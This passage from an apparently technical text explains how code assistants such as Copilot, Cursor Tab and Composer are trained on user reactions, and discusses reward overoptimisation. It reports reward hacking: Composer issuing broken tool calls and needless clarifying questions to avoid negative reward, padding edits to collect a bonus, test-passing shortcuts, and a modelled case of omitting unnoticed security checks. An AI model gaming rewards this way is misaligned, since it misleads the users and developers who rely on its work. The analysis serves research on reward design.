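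GitHub optimised the original Copilot mainly for acceptance rate, the share of shown suggestions that users accept. GitHub concedes in *The road to better completions* (2025) that this could favour a high volume of short, simple suggestions. A suggestion that only closes a bracket is easy to accept but saves almost no work. GitHub therefore also began to optimise for accepted and retained characters.

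A character count can err in the other direction by favouring long suggestions, which add more to it than short ones. GitHub had a similar problem in training when an early model learned to write overly long completions padded with comments, so the team penalised unnecessary commentary.

### Cursor Tab's direct reward

Cursor trains Tab on users' responses without a reward model or a judge in between. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain explain the idea in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (2025) with a simplified reward of +0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If a user would accept a suggestion with probability $p$, showing it earns on average

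$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

Showing the suggestion therefore has a higher expected reward than showing nothing exactly when $p$ is above 25%. The expected reward is 0.35 for a suggestion with a 60% chance of acceptance and -0.15 for one with a 10% chance. A developer could set a different threshold $t$ by using a reward of $1-t$ for acceptance and $-t$ for rejection, which gives an expected reward of $p-t$.

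Correctness affects this reward only by changing how often programmers accept a suggestion. Suppose they accept the faulty program A 40% of the time and the correct program B 20% of the time. The average reward is 0.15 for showing A and -0.05 for showing B. The policy that maximizes this reward therefore shows A. If it could write only B, it would get a higher reward by showing nothing.

A flat reward per suggestion also encourages a model to split long suggestions into short ones. A ten-line block with a 60% chance of acceptance has an expected reward of 0.35. Offering the same lines one at a time, each with a 90% chance of acceptance, has a total expected reward of 6.5. Cursor's real reward accounts for the size of a suggestion and the possibility of jumping elsewhere in the code and suggesting more, but Jackson and colleagues do not give its formula.

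Cursor could instead have trained a separate filter to hide suggestions that users would probably reject. In 2022, the programmer Parth Thakkar found that Copilot had such a filter. It computed a score from 11 features, including the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion, and Copilot showed nothing if the score was below 15%. Jackson and colleagues believe the score estimated the chance of acceptance, though they could not confirm this. Unlike a filter, policy-gradient training can also teach the model to write better suggestions.

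Policy-gradient training needs users' reactions to the current model's suggestions, so Cursor releases new versions of Tab throughout the day. Releasing a version and collecting the data for the next training step takes one and a half to two hours. Tab receives 400 million requests a day, or 25 to 33 million in that time.

The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Users therefore seem to have accepted about as many suggestions as before ($0.79 \times 1.28 \approx 1.01$), so the gain seems to have come almost entirely from fewer unwanted ones. If the old acceptance rate had been 30%, for example, every 70 unwanted suggestions would have fallen to about 49. Jackson and colleagues do not report the actual acceptance rate, a margin of error, whether they assigned users to the two models at random, or how much of the accepted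 code stayed in users' files.

GitHub made a similar tradeoff with Copilot's next edit suggestions, which propose changes near the cursor as well as continuations of the current line. In A/B experiments, the May 2025 release showed suggestions 18.8% less often than the previous version and had a 23.2% higher acceptance rate, which again leaves the number of accepted suggestions almost unchanged. The November release showed suggestions 24.5% less often and had a 26.5% higher acceptance rate, so users probably accepted slightly fewer suggestions. They also hid suggestions about a quarter less often.

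### Copilot's indirect reward

In 2026 Microsoft replaced three Copilot models with one that can continue the text at the cursor, edit nearby lines or propose a change elsewhere. Previously, if a programmer typed `class Fa` in a program about feeding penguins, the completion model ran first and could only add letters, so it suggested `FastingPenguin`. The new model can replace `Fa` with `Fish`, or suggest nothing.

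Microsoft trained the new model with rewards from an LLM judge, after adjusting the judge's instructions so that its verdicts better matched records of which suggestions users had accepted or dismissed. Users' reactions therefore affect the reward only indirectly. The judge can grade several responses to the same moment in an editing session, which is one advantage over Cursor's method, where a live user reacts to only one.

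Each training example includes a reference answer, often taken from a recorded edit. The reward is always 0 or 1, and the grader sets it according to whether the reference and the model's response contain edits:

| Reference answer | Model's response | Condition for a reward of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | No edit | Always met |
| No edit | One or more edits | Never met |
| One or more edits | No edit | A judge scores the decision to stay silent at 0.5 or higher |
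| One edit | One or more edits | A judge scores the response at 0.8 or higher, treating the reference as the start of a good answer |
| Several edits | One or more edits | A judge scores the response at 0.8 or higher, treating the reference as one example of a good answer |

Fixed rules can also set the reward to 0, for example when an edit is malformed or stops previously working code from compiling. The model can earn the reward for an edit that differs from the reference if the judge rates it as equally useful.

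Microsoft's data filters require a lower score for making no suggestion than for suggesting an edit, although different judges produce the two scores. Microsoft found that models performed better with users when the filters were lenient towards silence in ambiguous cases. In Cursor's simplified scheme, by contrast, the sizes of the rewards for accepted and rejected suggestions determine how often the model should stay silent.

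During the first phase of training, the policy wrote eight responses to each example. If five pass and the baseline is the average reward, each passing response has an advantage of +0.375 and each failing one −0.625. Microsoft left out examples that almost all or too few responses passed, because they taught the model little or made the updates noisy.

The main judge already applied 14 criteria but missed some recurring errors, including one where the model wrote the right line in the wrong place. For example, if a programmer had added a `password` field after `email` in one part of a file, the model might add it before `email` in another. Microsoft suspected that adding a criterion would make the judge worse at applying the others, so it built a second judge for this error alone. This auxiliary judge runs only when the reference or the response inserts code. If the response fails its check,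 the reward is 0, regardless of the main judge's result.

A second auxiliary judge checks whether ghost text is complete enough to use. For example, it rejects a function's first line without the body, or a test without its assertion, if the reference answer included the missing part. Microsoft added this judge after users kept fewer characters in an early test, because it suspected that they were accepting a promising start and then rewriting it. After Microsoft added the judge and new training examples of longer completions, the average insertion rose from 38 to 59 characters. Microsoft did not test either auxiliary judge separately from the examples it added at the same time.

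Microsoft had earlier used a simple rule to encourage the model to propose related edits together. The rule added 0.1 to the judge's score for a response with two edits and 0.2 for one with three or more, and subtracted 0.1 for a single edit. The bonus required a judge's score of at least 0.7, but models still learned to collect it by adding pointless edits such as trivial comments. Nine models trained with variants of the bonus made slightly more edits than nine trained without it (a median of 1.41 against 1.33 per response), but an LLM judge approved fewer of them. The two groups also differed in other ways, so this is only rough evidence of the bonus's effect.

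### Copilot's live experiments

Microsoft first removed the separate completion model without giving its replacement any extra training in completion. Accepted suggestions fell by 22.45% and characters retained after 30 seconds by 18.99%. The team then trained the replacement further on many more examples of ghost text and compared the final version with the old pair of models. One experiment changed only the model, while another also included four changes to the editor.

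The last column of the table isolates one of those four changes by comparing two groups that both had the new model and the other three editor changes.

| Measure | New model alone | New model and editor changes | One editor change alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shown | +7.73% | +4.78% | −5.31% |
| Accepted | +2.92% | +4.43% | −1.53% |
| Dismissed | +12.24% | −10.06% | −22.40% |
| Ignored | +9.31% | +5.64% | −5.77% |
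| Characters retained after 30 seconds | −13.27% | −3.25% | +1.41% |
| Characters retained after 5 minutes | −11.56% | −2.42% | +2.03% |
| Time to display | −10.82% | −11.00% | +4.27% |

With the new model alone, users dismissed more suggestions and kept less code, even though the number they accepted hardly changed. With the editor changes, users dismissed fewer suggestions, and the remaining drop in characters kept was small enough to be due to chance.

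The evidence for the 10.06% fall in dismissals is weaker than its $p$-value of 0.045 suggests, because each experiment tracked 12 measures. If a change had no effect, 12 independent measures would still give at least one result under the usual threshold of 0.05 about 46% of the time. The Bonferroni correction allows for this by dividing the threshold by the number of measures, which gives about 0.004. Microsoft acknowledges that the fall does not meet this stricter threshold.

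The 12.24% rise in dismissals with the new model alone also misses that significance threshold ($p = 0.049$), but both drops in retained characters meet it, so the stronger evidence against the new model alone is that people kept less of its code. Microsoft also tested 24 candidate models in live experiments over the whole project and chose the winners by their results, which tends to exaggerate the winners' advantages.

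The development team announced "measurable improvements in user satisfaction" in VS Code's *Building the new GitHub Copilot Inline Suggestions Model* (September 2026), but the survey in the later technical report gives only weak support for this. Microsoft contacted about 200 of the most active users during an internal trial of the new model, and 25 replied. Three thought the suggestions had improved, and the other 22 noticed no difference. The respondents knew they were in an experiment and were comparing the new version with their memory of the old one.

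### How display changes the signal

Before the editor change in the last column, the editor sometimes displayed the same suggestion again in a different form after a user ignored ghost text and moved the cursor. Microsoft stopped this repetition and used the same model for both groups, so the change did not affect the quality of the code. Dismissals fell by 22.40%, which easily meets the stricter limit, while accepted suggestions and retained characters did not change significantly.

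A model trained on raw dismissals from the earlier editor would have been penalized each time a user closed one of these repeated suggestions. The penalty would have discouraged the model from suggesting that code, even though the editor had caused the annoyance by repeating it.

The results also show how much the final product depends on this change. The second and third comparisons used the same group of users, who had the full set of editor changes. Their dismissals were 0.90 times those of users with the old system and 0.78 times those of users without this change. Dividing the first figure by the second implies that the new model, with only the other three changes, would have produced about 16% more dismissals than the old system. The estimate is rough because both figures have wide margins of error.

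How soon suggestions appeared also affected acceptance. Copilot normally shows the first useful part of a suggestion as soon as it arrives and then reveals the rest. When Microsoft turned this off, users accepted 10.22% fewer suggestions. For another group, Microsoft returned to an older technique for speeding up the model's responses. Suggestions took 11.44% longer to appear, and users accepted 7.87% fewer. Neither change significantly affected the number of characters that users kept.

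The form of a suggestion matters too, though the evidence is less direct. In the final product, users dismissed 1.74% of ghost text suggestions and 5.29% of suggestions in other forms, such as a side-by-side rewrite. Ghost text is less intrusive, but it also tends to contain different code, so display may explain only part of the gap. A developer who trains on these reactions should at least compare suggestions that appeared in the same form and at similar speed. Otherwise the reward may favour whatever code the editor presents most conveniently, much as the display order in Copilot Arena favoured the top completion.

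### Snowflake and RLinf

Snowflake (2026), a data platform company, built a small model to complete database queries written in SQL. Running a half-written query usually gives a developer no useful information, so execution feedback was of little use as a reward. Snowflake instead used language models to work out what its employees had been trying to write. From the queries that an employee ran after a suggestion, the models picked the one that had developed from the unfinished text and extracted the part that belonged at the cursor.

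Some of these completions were impossible to predict, for example because they included a name that appeared nowhere in the available context. Snowflake shortened each one to the longest useful part that the model could have inferred, or to nothing. When the model was trained on the shortened completions with supervised fine-tuning, an LLM judge rated 37.4% of its suggestions fully useful, compared with 23.9% when it was trained on the original completions.

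Snowflake then used reinforcement learning to train the model when to make a suggestion and how long to make it. In a development experiment, a reward from an LLM judge raised the share of fully useful suggestions from 31.8% to 36.1%, while a reward based on similarity to the reference text raised it to 33.1%. One early reward put so much weight on avoiding bad suggestions that the model made none on most prompts. Other early models were usually right but often suggested only a single word, which users didn't find very helpful.

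In the live product, the acceptance rate rose from 17.80% to 26.35%, even though the new model made 20% more suggestions. Snowflake compared two similar seven-day periods and doesn't describe random assignment, so differences between the periods could have contributed to the rise. The new model also took only 29% as long to respond as the old one. Copilot's experiments show that people accept more suggestions when the suggestions arrive sooner, so faster responses may explain some of the rise.

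Snowflake also found that a meaningful share of dismissed suggestions matched the query the user eventually ran. Cursor's simplified reward would have assigned −0.25 to each of these correct predictions.

Cursor, Microsoft and Snowflake were all reporting on their own products and have an interest in presenting a new release favourably. Microsoft's account is the most informative because it includes margins of error and experiments that went badly.

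RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* (2025) describes an open version of Cursor's method. The developers of RLinf, an open framework for reinforcement learning, adapted Continue, an open-source coding assistant. The software records an acceptance if the user presses Tab, and a rejection if the user makes another edit or doesn't press Tab within ten seconds.

The ten-second rule counts every ignored suggestion as a rejection, so it can mislabel suggestions that users are still reading carefully. In Copilot Arena, users took a median of nine seconds to choose the lower of two completions, so a ten-second limit could cut off many considered choices. Raising the limit, however, would delay the model's reward.

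RLinf used a simplified form of PPO because one response per prompt is too few for GRPO. The team had too few users, so in the published results an LLM judge scored completions from 0 to 10 in their place. The average score of a 1.5-billion-parameter model rose from 4.5 to 6.9, slightly above that of a 32-billion-parameter model from the same family. This shows that the training software works with a consistent judge, but real users may be much less consistent.

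### Selection, convenience and delayed bugs

Users can react only to suggestions that they see. If the model shows nothing when 60% of users would have accepted its suggestion, the reward is 0, the same as when it had nothing useful to offer. Training can correct this mistake only if the model sometimes shows a suggestion in similar situations, which is one reason for letting the policy behave partly at random. In its tests, Snowflake could also find missed opportunities by checking what the employee wrote after the model showed nothing.

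The users in the data are also a selected group. Someone who turns suggestions off leaves no further reactions, and someone who programs all day leaves many more than an occasional user. Microsoft reduces the influence of heavy users in its experiments by averaging over users and capping each person's retained characters at 35,000. This helps when evaluating a finished model, but a developer who trains directly on the logs would need to balance the data across users in a similar way.

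Convenience affects how programmers respond to the suggestions they see. A programmer may dismiss a correct suggestion because it covers the line she is reading, or may accept one by accident. In Microsoft's survey, six of the 16 people who answered the question about problems and improvements complained about how suggestions behaved in the editor. Their complaints included suggestions that intercepted the Tab or Enter key, appeared during typing or were hard to dismiss.

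Users also disagree about how often they want to be interrupted. Steenhoek and Abdullaev report in *Tune GitHub Copilot Inline Suggestions with Configurable Eagerness* (2026) that some developers asked for fewer suggestions and others for more, and no default suited both groups. Microsoft trained one model to work at three levels of eagerness, which differ in how often it makes a suggestion and how large the edit is. Under Cursor's simplified reward, the first group might want a threshold of 40% and the second 15%. A single threshold of 25% would then interrupt the first group too often and withhold suggestions the second group would welcome.

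Bugs are the hardest of these problems to correct for, because the programmer usually accepts the code before anyone has tested it. The VS Code documentation advises people to run the relevant tests before relying on an accepted suggestion, but by then the log already contains the acceptance. Copilot's longest retention window is five minutes, while the bug report about program A arrived two days later. Even a longer window would help little, because the fix to A changes a single word, so nearly all of the faulty program's characters would still count as retained.

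## Coding agents: users' reactions as rewards

A programmer reacts to an inline suggestion within seconds, and the reaction concerns a few lines. A coding agent may read a dozen files, run commands and edit several modules before its user responds, perhaps by keeping the edits, undoing them or typing a complaint. That response applies to the whole result, so to train on it, developers have to work out which of the agent's actions made the result good or bad.

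This credit assignment problem gets worse as sessions get longer. Suppose a session's score is the sum of its steps' scores, each with the same amount of independent noise. The total for 50 steps has 50 times the noise variance of a single step's score, so estimating one step's effect from the totals takes about 50 times as many sessions as estimating it from that step's own scores.

Learning from live users is also difficult because each request produces only one attempt. In simulation, developers can run 16 or 128 attempts at the same task and compare them, as Dmytro Dzhulgakov of the infrastructure company Fireworks explains in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*. With a single attempt, a complaint may mean that the agent did badly or that the task was hard. Developers can separate the two only by averaging over many sessions.

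### Composer's five-hour cycle

In March 2026 Cursor extended the live training it had used for Tab to its coding agent, Composer. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a repeating cycle that takes about five hours. The editor records how users respond to the current version, and Cursor turns billions of tokens from these interactions into rewards, which it uses to adjust the model's weights. If the new version passes Cursor's release checks, it goes live behind Auto, the setting in which Cursor picks the model.

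Cursor also trains Composer in simulated coding environments, but the company finds computers much easier to simulate than the people using them. Training on live users' reactions removes the error that comes from simulating those people. It cannot build a model from scratch, though, because people stop using a bad agent and then provide no feedback.

The short cycle keeps the data close to on-policy (produced by the model being trained), as policy-gradient training requires. Developers can reweight older sessions by the ratio of their probabilities under the new and old policies, but a session's ratio is the product of its tokens' ratios. If the new policy is 1% more likely to write each of 1,000 tokens, the ratio is $1.01^{1000}$, or about 21,000, and a few sessions would dominate the update. PPO avoids this by clipping each token's ratio, which introduces some bias.

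Training on old data can also push a habit too far. Suppose users liked an agent's explanations when it wrote few of them. Repeated training on those reactions would lead the agent to keep adding explanations after users had grown tired of them, because the old sessions contain no complaints about excess. Jackson and colleagues cite this kind of overoptimisation as a reason to avoid stale data.

In A/B experiments on Composer 1.5, the agent's edits persisted in the codebase 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and latency fell by 10.3%. The post gives no confidence intervals, sample sizes or starting rates, but chance is probably not the main worry. If 60% of edits persisted before and the 2.28% gain is relative, about 20,000 independent edits in each group would usually be enough to detect it, and Cursor has far more traffic than that.

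The missing definitions matter more, because an edit might count as persisting after ten minutes or after a month, and a person or a model has to decide which follow-ups show dissatisfaction. Cursor doesn't publish the reward formula either, so outsiders can't tell how closely the experiment's measures matched what training rewarded. Federico Cassano, who led research on Composer 2, told Sequoia Capital that Cursor looks for signs that a user was happy or sad, but he would not describe the reward in detail. The drop in latency also makes the result harder to interpret, since users may complain less about an agent that answers sooner.

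### Two ways to avoid a negative reward

Jackson and colleagues report two cases of reward hacking during live training. One involved tool calls, the structured commands an agent uses to read files or run programs. Cursor originally discarded examples with invalid calls, and Composer began to issue invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail.

Invented payoffs show why. Suppose success earns +1 and failure −1, so an attempt with success probability $p$ earns $2p-1$ on average:

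| Action | Easy task ($p = 0.9$) | Hard task ($p = 0.2$) |
|---|---|---|
| Honest attempt | +0.8 | −0.6 |
| Broken call, discarded | 0 | 0 |
| Broken call, counted as a failure | −1 | −1 |

Under the original rule, the model does better by making a broken call than by honestly attempting the hard task. Training ignored broken calls, so no update rewarded them directly. But each negative reward makes an honest attempt less likely, and since the probabilities of all possible outputs sum to one, the alternatives become more likely, including broken calls. Cursor fixed this by including broken calls as negative examples. An honest attempt then never does worse than a broken call, because its expected reward, $2p-1$, cannot fall below −1.

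The other case involved clarifying questions. Part of Composer's reward came from the edits it made, so code that it did not write could not count against it. Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking the user something instead. A question is the right response to an ambiguous request, but the reward protected questions just as well when the request was clear. With the same payoffs and a 40% chance that an edit succeeds:

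| Action | Ambiguous request | Clear but difficult request |
|---|---|---|
| Edit | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Question, no penalty | 0 | 0 |
| Question, with a penalty of 0.5 if needless | 0 | −0.5 |

Cursor noticed through monitoring that Composer was making fewer edits. It changed the reward function to stabilise the edit rate, but does not say how. The last row shows one change that would work if there is a way to tell needless questions from useful ones. In Cursor Tab, a reward of 0 for silence does little harm because the programmer keeps typing, whereas an agent that only asks a question leaves the task undone.

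### Evaluation and instruction in one reply

Labeling a user's reply "dissatisfied" discards much of its content. For example, "You should have checked the file first" expresses disapproval but also specifies a better action. *OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) calls these the evaluative and directive parts of a reply and trains on both. Its software connects to OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant.

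For the evaluative part, a judge model reads the assistant's output and the user's next message, then votes +1, −1 or 0. The majority vote becomes the reward. The judge is instructed to count a request for changes as negative and moving on to the next task as positive. With only one response per request, the reward itself serves as the advantage.

For the directive part, the judge decides whether the reply contains a useful correction and, if so, condenses it into a hint of one to three sentences. The method then applies the self-distillation described earlier, pulling the policy toward a copy that has read the hint. In the example, a reward of −1 lowers the probability of the whole response, while the hint mainly raises the probability of reading the file before doing anything else. The full loss adds the two parts:

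$$\mathcal{L} = w_{\text{reward}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{reward}} + w_{\text{hint}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{hint}}$$

Both weights are 1 by default. If a reply contains no usable correction, only the reward term applies.

A poor hint can pull the copy so far from the policy that training becomes unstable. Wang and colleagues therefore limit the log ratio between copy and policy at each token. They also generate three candidate hints and keep the one that makes the copy's most likely tokens overlap most with the policy's. An empty hint would give perfect overlap, so the judge must first reject useless hints. With a 32-billion-parameter model, learning a user's preferences took an average of 12.5 sessions when hints were selected this way and 16.1 when they were chosen at random.

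A language model simulated the users in these experiments. It played a student, a teaching assistant and a teacher, who used the AI assistant for school mathematics homework. The student rejected answers with bold text or numbered lists, the teaching assistant wanted at least 100 tokens of grading comments, and the teacher wanted warm phrases. The table gives the average number of sessions before a 4-billion-parameter model's first response satisfied a user three times in a row. Mem0 stores notes about the user and does not change the model's weights.

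| Method | One model shared by all three users | A separate model for each user |
|---|---|---|
| Reward and hints | 10.3 | 15.0 |
| Reward only | 14.1 | 21.1 |
| Hints only | 29.7 | 29.4 |
| Mem0 | 14.5 | 15.1 |

Combining the two signals helped, but with a separate model for each user, training was no faster than keeping notes. Hints alone look weak here, though they did better in the paper's first version. According to The Decoder's *OpenClaw-RL trains AI agents "simply by talking"*, hints alone scored 0.72 for personalisation after 16 training steps, close to the combined method's 0.76 after eight.

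A short script could check all three preferences, and none is about code. Wang and colleagues also trained a software engineering agent, but its feedback came from tests and other program output, and they measured its progress on its training tasks. Their paper therefore doesn't show whether programmers' replies can improve an agent's code.

Simulated users may also be better at recognising when an agent needs correcting than at conveying what the user wants. *TellOnce* (2026), which studies agents that remember corrections, checked its simulated user against 790 judgements by five real researchers. The simulator recognised 95% of the occasions that needed a correction, but its feedback recovered the researcher's preference only 67% of the time.

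### Replies from working engineers

For *The Verification Horizon*, Alibaba's Qwen Team (2026) collected 125,528 sessions in which senior engineers at the company used a coding assistant for their daily work. An LLM judge read each reply from an engineer and labelled the assistant's work before it. Excluding opening requests, 76.6% of the labels were neutral, 20.0% negative and 3.5% positive. Satisfied engineers usually just moved on to the next request.

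The two judges treat that silence differently. OpenClaw-RL's judge would score many of these replies as +1, while Qwen's was told to prefer "neutral" when in doubt. Qwen's judge also rated 98.9% of users' reactions as reasonable, but it worked from a shortened transcript without most of the tool output, so it could assess whether a complaint was plausible but often not whether it was correct.

The team trained on these labels with a version of KTO. It split each session into spans, one per user request, and computed KTO's implied reward separately for each span. A complaint about the agent's work on the third request does not count against the first two spans, but it does count against every token in the third. The reference point is a running average of the span rewards, and neutral spans get the ordinary fine-tuning loss.

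The resulting model solved 59.8% of SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked set of real software issues, compared with 54.2% for supervised fine-tuning that ignored the labels. On an internal benchmark, the share rose from 14.8% to 28.1%. The comparison uses each method's best checkpoint, which tends to inflate the results, and it measures completed tasks rather than whether engineers were happier with the agent.

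In a simpler experiment, the team kept supervised fine-tuning but dropped every negative span, and the average score on three SWE-bench benchmarks fell from 41.8% to 37.2%. A span that ends in a complaint may still contain sensible searches, correct commands and mostly sound edits, so discarding it removes those examples along with the mistake. Reducing the weight of negative spans by a fifth raised the score to 44.4%, but halving the weight gave 35.1%, worse than removing the spans altogether, which suggests that the exact values are noisy.

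### Surviving code and merged changes

What happens to the code later gives developers another signal, one that does not depend on users writing anything. Xingyao Wang, Valerie Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes*, studied sessions with the OpenHands coding agent. They divided each session into segments, running from a user's message to the point where the agent declares that it has finished, and traced code commits back to the segments that produced them. A segment's survival score is

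$$\text{survival}(s) = \frac{\text{lines from } s \text{ that remain in the final merged change}}{\text{lines that } s \text{ added or modified}}$$

The simpler alternative is whether the project merged the proposed change. A merge gives every contributing segment the same credit, even if a later segment replaced its code or the user fixed it by hand. Survival scores distinguish these cases but are harder to obtain. Of about 152,000 segments, only 4% had a survival score and 6% a merge label.

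To learn from the rest, the researchers had a language model label each segment for 24 features, such as skipped tests, misunderstood requests and frustrated users. They then trained a critic, a form of reward model, to predict both these features and the outcomes where they were known. Survival was a better training label than merging, even though the training data had about half as many examples of it. On real sessions, critics trained only on benchmark results scored a successful segment above an unsuccessful one 45% to 48% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

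Survival, like Copilot's retained characters, does not measure correctness. Program A scores 0.83 if a programmer repairs its last line before the merge, but 1 if nobody notices the fault until afterwards, so the same program gets a higher reward when its fault is harder to notice.

### Defects that users cannot see

Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that live training gives a model more opportunities for reward hacking, but argue that hacks are harder to sustain because real users who want their work done will object, whereas in a simulation cheating produces a higher score. They add that if the reward truly captures what users want, raising it improves the model by definition. However, it is difficult to ensure that the reward does capture this.

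Cursor's own two cases only partly support the argument. A user could easily see that a tool call had failed or that the agent had asked a question instead of editing. But users' objections can correct a model only if the reward includes them, so complaints about the broken calls could not affect training while Cursor was discarding those examples. Cursor caught the decline in editing through its own monitoring.

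The argument is much weaker for defects that users don't notice. Suppose an agent omits a security check, which makes a change shorter and raises its expected reward by $g$ if nobody notices. If the user does notice, the reward falls by $L$. With a probability $d$ of detection before Cursor computes the reward, the omission pays when

$$(1-d)\,g > d\,L, \quad\text{or}\quad d < \frac{g}{g+L}$$

If the agent gains 0.1 for an omission that goes unnoticed and loses 1 for one that is caught, omissions raise its average reward as long as users catch fewer than about 9% of them. Users will notice almost every failed command. But Composer currently receives most of its feedback within an hour, and users may notice very few missing security checks in that time. Even the paid evaluators described earlier approved almost half of one trained model's wrong programs.

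Evidence from ordinary projects suggests that this is a practical problem. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 coding-agent sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to be logged. In 41% of sessions the agent wrote practically all of the committed code, a practice known as vibe coding. Developers kept 65.0% of the agent's code in these sessions, compared with 55.9% when they wrote part of the code themselves. Yet vibe-coded changes introduced about 3.2 times as many security vulnerabilities per committed line as jointly written changes, and 3.8 times as many as code that people wrote alone.

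Rewarding code for being kept would therefore have favoured the sessions with the less secure code. Baumann and colleagues caution that the higher survival rate could reflect better code or less scrutiny. The vulnerability counts come from an automatic scanner, which can raise false alarms, and people may choose vibe coding for different kinds of projects, so the comparison does not prove that vibe coding causes the vulnerabilities. It shows that keeping code is poor evidence that someone has checked it.

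The same developers corrected the agent, reported failures or interrupted it in about half of all turns. But users who often complain about visible problems may still not report invisible ones, so a policy trained on their reactions would learn mainly about the visible ones.

Waiting longer would reveal more defects, but training needs fresh data. If a vulnerability surfaces after three weeks, a model updated every five hours will have gone through about 100 versions. Cursor expects feedback to become rarer as agents take on longer tasks, but also clearer, because users will judge a complete outcome. Cassano told Sequoia Capital that the training cycle will eventually have to lengthen to match. Even then, users may see only that a finished feature works and miss defects such as vulnerabilities.

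Developers can add checks that do not depend on the user noticing anything. In a separate experiment with rewards from tests, the Qwen Team monitored everything the agent did and penalised shortcuts such as looking up the original fix online. Averaged over three SWE-bench benchmarks, the share of attempts that passed the tests by such shortcuts fell from 28.6% to 0.6%, and the share that passed without them rose from 40.2% to 60.5%. But the same monitor supplied both the penalties and these figures, so an attempt that passed by a shortcut it failed to recognise would be counted as passing without one.

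## When to stop: training steps, rounds of feedback and release

Training on people's judgements involves three loops. Within a run, the policy takes hundreds or thousands of small steps towards higher reward. Between runs, developers collect new judgements and update the reward model or the judge. In the outermost loop, developers decide whether a version is good enough to release to users. Each loop needs its own stopping rule, because a check quick enough to repeat every hundred steps is usually too weak to justify a release.

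### Overoptimisation curves

During a run, the reward model's score usually keeps rising, while the quality people would see rises for a time and then falls. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured both curves in a synthetic experiment. Because human labels would have cost too much, the researchers replaced the labellers with a 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT and treated its score as true quality (the "gold" score). They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the higher-scoring answer as the better one. They then trained smaller reward models on these labels, optimised policies against those models and checked the gold score along the way.

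*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) uses a gold model that is larger than the others because human preferences are too complex for a reward model to capture fully, and the difference in size imitates that gap.

Gao and colleagues measured how far a policy had moved by $d$, the square root of its KL divergence from the starting model. For reinforcement learning, the gold score followed

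$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants fitted to the data. (This $\beta$ is not the weight of the KL penalty, which earlier formulas also call $\beta$.) The slope is $\alpha - \beta - \beta \log d$, and setting it to zero puts the peak at

$$d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$$

With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.5$, the peak is at $d = e \approx 2.72$, or a KL divergence of about 7.4:

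| KL divergence | $d$ | Gold score | Share of peak score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 74% |
| 4 | 2.00 | 1.31 | 96% |
| 7.4 | 2.72 | 1.36 | 100% |
| 16 | 4.00 | 1.23 | 90% |
| 30 | 5.48 | 0.82 | 60% |
| 54.6 | 7.39 | 0.00 | 0% |

The peak is broad, so stopping somewhat early lowers the score only slightly, but its position depends heavily on $\beta$. If $\beta$ were 0.4, the best KL divergence would be about 20, and if it were 0.6, about 3.8. A developer who assumed 0.4 when the true value was 0.5 would train too long and end up 18% below the peak score.

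In the experiments, $\beta$ fell as the reward model grew, while $\alpha$ hardly changed, so policies trained against larger reward models could move further from the initial policy before their gold score fell. More labels also helped, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Using four times as many labels gave a substantial improvement that four passes over the same labels did not. The gold score of a 6-billion-parameter policy peaked at almost the same KL divergence as that of a 1.2-billion-parameter one.

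Best-of-$n$ sampling, in which the reward model picks the best of $n$ answers and the policy stays fixed, followed a different curve. Its gold score was $d(\alpha - \beta d)$, which peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$. Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence to reach the same gold score, so a KL limit that works for one method does not carry over to the other.

### Why developers cannot see the true curve

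A developer who works with human labellers sees only the reward model's rising score. Plotting a curve of human preferences as well would mean asking people to compare programs from many points in the run. Measuring one win rate to within two percentage points takes about 2,400 comparisons. Liu, Nguyen and colleagues recorded a time of 7.8 minutes per comparison for pairs of Python programs. At that rate, each point on the curve would take about 310 hours of work.

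Even then, the curve would measure labellers' approval. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment leaves out any gap between the labels and what people want, and for code that gap includes every fault the labellers miss.

### What later research changed

Direct preference optimisation has no separate reward model to exploit, but it can still overoptimise. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the same formula to DPO-like methods, using GPT-4's preferences in place of a gold score. The formula had half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence, but a quadratic in $d$ fitted about as well. The evidence is therefore stronger for a rise and fall than for that exact formula.

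Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the curve changes with the number of labels. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. Their theory treats training as picking a good answer from a large pool whose quality follows a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$. The best of $n$ answers beats the average by roughly $\sigma\sqrt{2\log n}$, and picking it costs a KL divergence of about $\log n$, so a policy with a KL budget of $K$ can gain at most $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. The labels set a second limit. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ answers, and nobody can reliably pick out a good answer that no comparison covers. Leaving constants aside, the achievable gain grows as

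$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\; K)}$$

A KL budget much larger than $\log M$ therefore adds risk but no gain. Going from 10,000 to 100,000 comparisons raises $\log M$ from 9.2 to 11.5, which supports a 25% larger KL budget and a gain about 12% larger.

The team tested the rule with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons on 1,000 prompts, some of them about code. The formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in results. Developers can use it to decide how fast to raise a KL budget as labels accumulate, but not what the budget should be for a particular project, because that depends on how well labels for one prompt carry over to others. The experiments used best-of-$n$ sampling and reweighting of the reference model's answers instead of PPO.

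### KL limits, held-out tests and fresh comparisons

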